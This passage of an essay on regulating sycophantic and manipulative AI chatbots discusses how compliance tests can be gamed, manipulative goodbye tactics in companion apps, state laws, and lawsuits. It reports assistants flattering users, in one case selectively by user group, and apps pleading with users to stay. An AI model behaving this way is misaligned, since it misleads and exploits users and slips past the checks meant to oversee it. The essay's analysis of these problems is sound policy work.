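| Candid | 90 | 0 | 910 | Yes |
| Contrarian | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |

The evasive version passes without correcting any more users than the original did. It tells the woman that only she can know what is right for her, whereas the original called her café investment wonderful. The contrarian version gets a perfect score by telling everyone they are wrong, which would make it useless to people who are right.

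A better rule would count corrections instead of endorsements and add messages in which the user is right. The company could still score better in the test than in use, for example if the test used a new account with no history while customers used an assistant that remembers them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, user profiles raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. If memory had the same effect, an assistant that scored 9% in the test would reach 16% in use.

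An average can also hide how an assistant treats a small group of users, whereas a can of lemonade contains the same amount of sugar whoever drinks it. Suppose that when users are wrong, an assistant flatters 2% of them every time and the rest 5% of the time. Its overall rate is 6.9%, so it passes comfortably. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to treat its simulated users in much this way.

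An assistant could also pass by luck. One with a true rate of 11% would endorse 100 or fewer of the 1,000 messages about one time in six. If the company could submit ten slightly different versions, each tested on new messages, the chance that at least one passed would be more than 80%.

Regulators would also have to choose among tests that disagree. Yang and colleagues examined three open models. After preference training, OLMo 3 was the most sycophantic of them on two benchmarks and the least sycophantic on the third. Some of these tests also count considerate phrasing as sycophancy, so a company could improve its score by making its assistant ruder.

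Secret test questions and tests inside the finished app would prevent some of this gaming. But many of the most important conversations have no set of correct answers to score against. To score advice about a quarrel between friends, an official has to decide which friend was right, whereas a chemist can measure the sugar in lemonade without deciding whether anyone should drink it.

### Rules that an official could check

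Some behavior is much easier to test. An inspector could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Flourish's rate of zero manipulative replies shows that a company can meet a strict limit on them, and few users would miss being told that their companion exists only for them. Of the possible rules for assistants, this limit most resembles those on trans fat.

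Washington's list includes simulated guilt and loneliness when a user says goodbye. It doesn't specifically mention the tactic that kept people longest in the experiment, which was hinting that the companion has one more thing to say, though a broader item on statements designed to discourage breaks might cover it. A law that listed only the cruder tactics could push companies towards the one that works best and annoys people least, much as drinks makers cut sugar to just below 5 grams.

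Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also limits minors by default to one hour in a single session and two hours a day across a company's chatbots. It turns off push notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The defaults reduce how much a company gains from holding a minor's attention, but they don't make an assistant more candid.

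The law will require independent audits less often than its other checks. Large companies must have one by 2029 and then every two years. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year, a company could release about ten major updates between audits. The law partly addresses this by requiring a risk assessment before each substantial change, and an extra audit if that assessment finds a greater risk to children. However, the company writes the assessment itself, and the public sees only a high-level summary of each audit.

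### Lawsuits against AI companies

Bryce Martinez lost in court because he couldn't show which company's food had made him ill. People who sue over a chatbot usually know which one they used, and the company may still have the conversation. If a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of such conversations, Adam's Law will require it to keep the records for at least three years. But a transcript doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, so proving causation, one of the main obstacles in the food cases, remains difficult.

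Some of the best-known cases have ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and said she was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled in the case on whether the US Constitution protects what chatbots say. A ban on flattery is an obvious target for a free-speech challenge because it restricts what an assistant may say, while limits on session length are probably easier to defend.

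On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). As in San Francisco's case against food makers, the states may not need to prove what made a particular person ill. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that there are also dozens of private suits.

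OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers and says that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average gives little information about the teenagers most at risk. If 95% of them spent 10 minutes a day and the other 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

These suits follow a major success against social media. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children, ending a trial over teenage addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Both requests are self-interested, but the stronger food measures also covered competing firms.

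The suits could also force OpenAI to hand over records, as earlier lawsuits did with tobacco companies. Internal tests comparing flattering and less flattering versions would show what the company knew about how flattery affects return visits. AI companies run A/B tests routinely, so the evidence should be easier to find if courts let the states request it.

### The case against regulation

Industry groups say the new laws are too vague to follow. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, called the New York bill's definitions subjective and warned that they would discourage useful AI for young people. He also argued that the bill should protect children under 13 instead of everyone under 18. Some neutral observers also worry about vagueness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*,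 that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The possible fines make this more serious. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If each undeserved compliment counted as a violation, a million could bring $25 billion in fines. A court is very unlikely to impose that, but a careful lawyer might still advise a company to remove most encouragement from its assistant, including the kind that helps a discouraged student keep going.

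Some of the New York rules could make an assistant less safe. One bars it from using personal or health information that a minor shared in an earlier session. If a girl mentions on Monday that she is recovering from an eating disorder and asks on Tuesday for a strict diet, the assistant would have to answer as if it didn't know. The rule makes sense as protection against a companion that exploits a child's secrets, but it needs an exception for safety.

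The laws may also cover products they weren't meant to restrict. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered tutoring tools and coding assistants. The final version exempts research and productivity tools, but only if they can't respond on other subjects. A homework tutor that can also talk about a student's bad day would probably still be covered.

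Companies could respond by excluding minors, since most of the duties in Adam's Law apply only to companies that allow them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly objected that California's separate law on addictive social media features would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI nevertheless supported Adam's Law. A large company can afford age checks and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, although the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032.

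Other critics object to letting private individuals sue, as Washington does. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) quotes a business coalition's warning that lawsuits would create uncertainty for companies trying to comply in good faith. But a user may notice a harmful conversation long before a regulator does.

The strongest objection is that everyday flattery may do too little harm to justify any of these measures. Ibrahim and colleagues found only a slight fall in adults' satisfaction with their social lives, and GPT-5 became less flattering without a law requiring it. I find this objection fairly persuasive for adults who use general assistants, at least until there are longer trials. It is less persuasive for AI companions that plead with users to stay, because that behavior is easy to identify and difficult to justify.

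The new laws could provide some of the missing evidence. Washington's and New York's start six months before most of California's, and many states have no such law, so researchers could compare teenagers across states, which Chile's nationwide law didn't allow. The comparison would fail if companies changed their assistants everywhere to avoid maintaining several versions, but that would show that a few states can change the product for the whole country.
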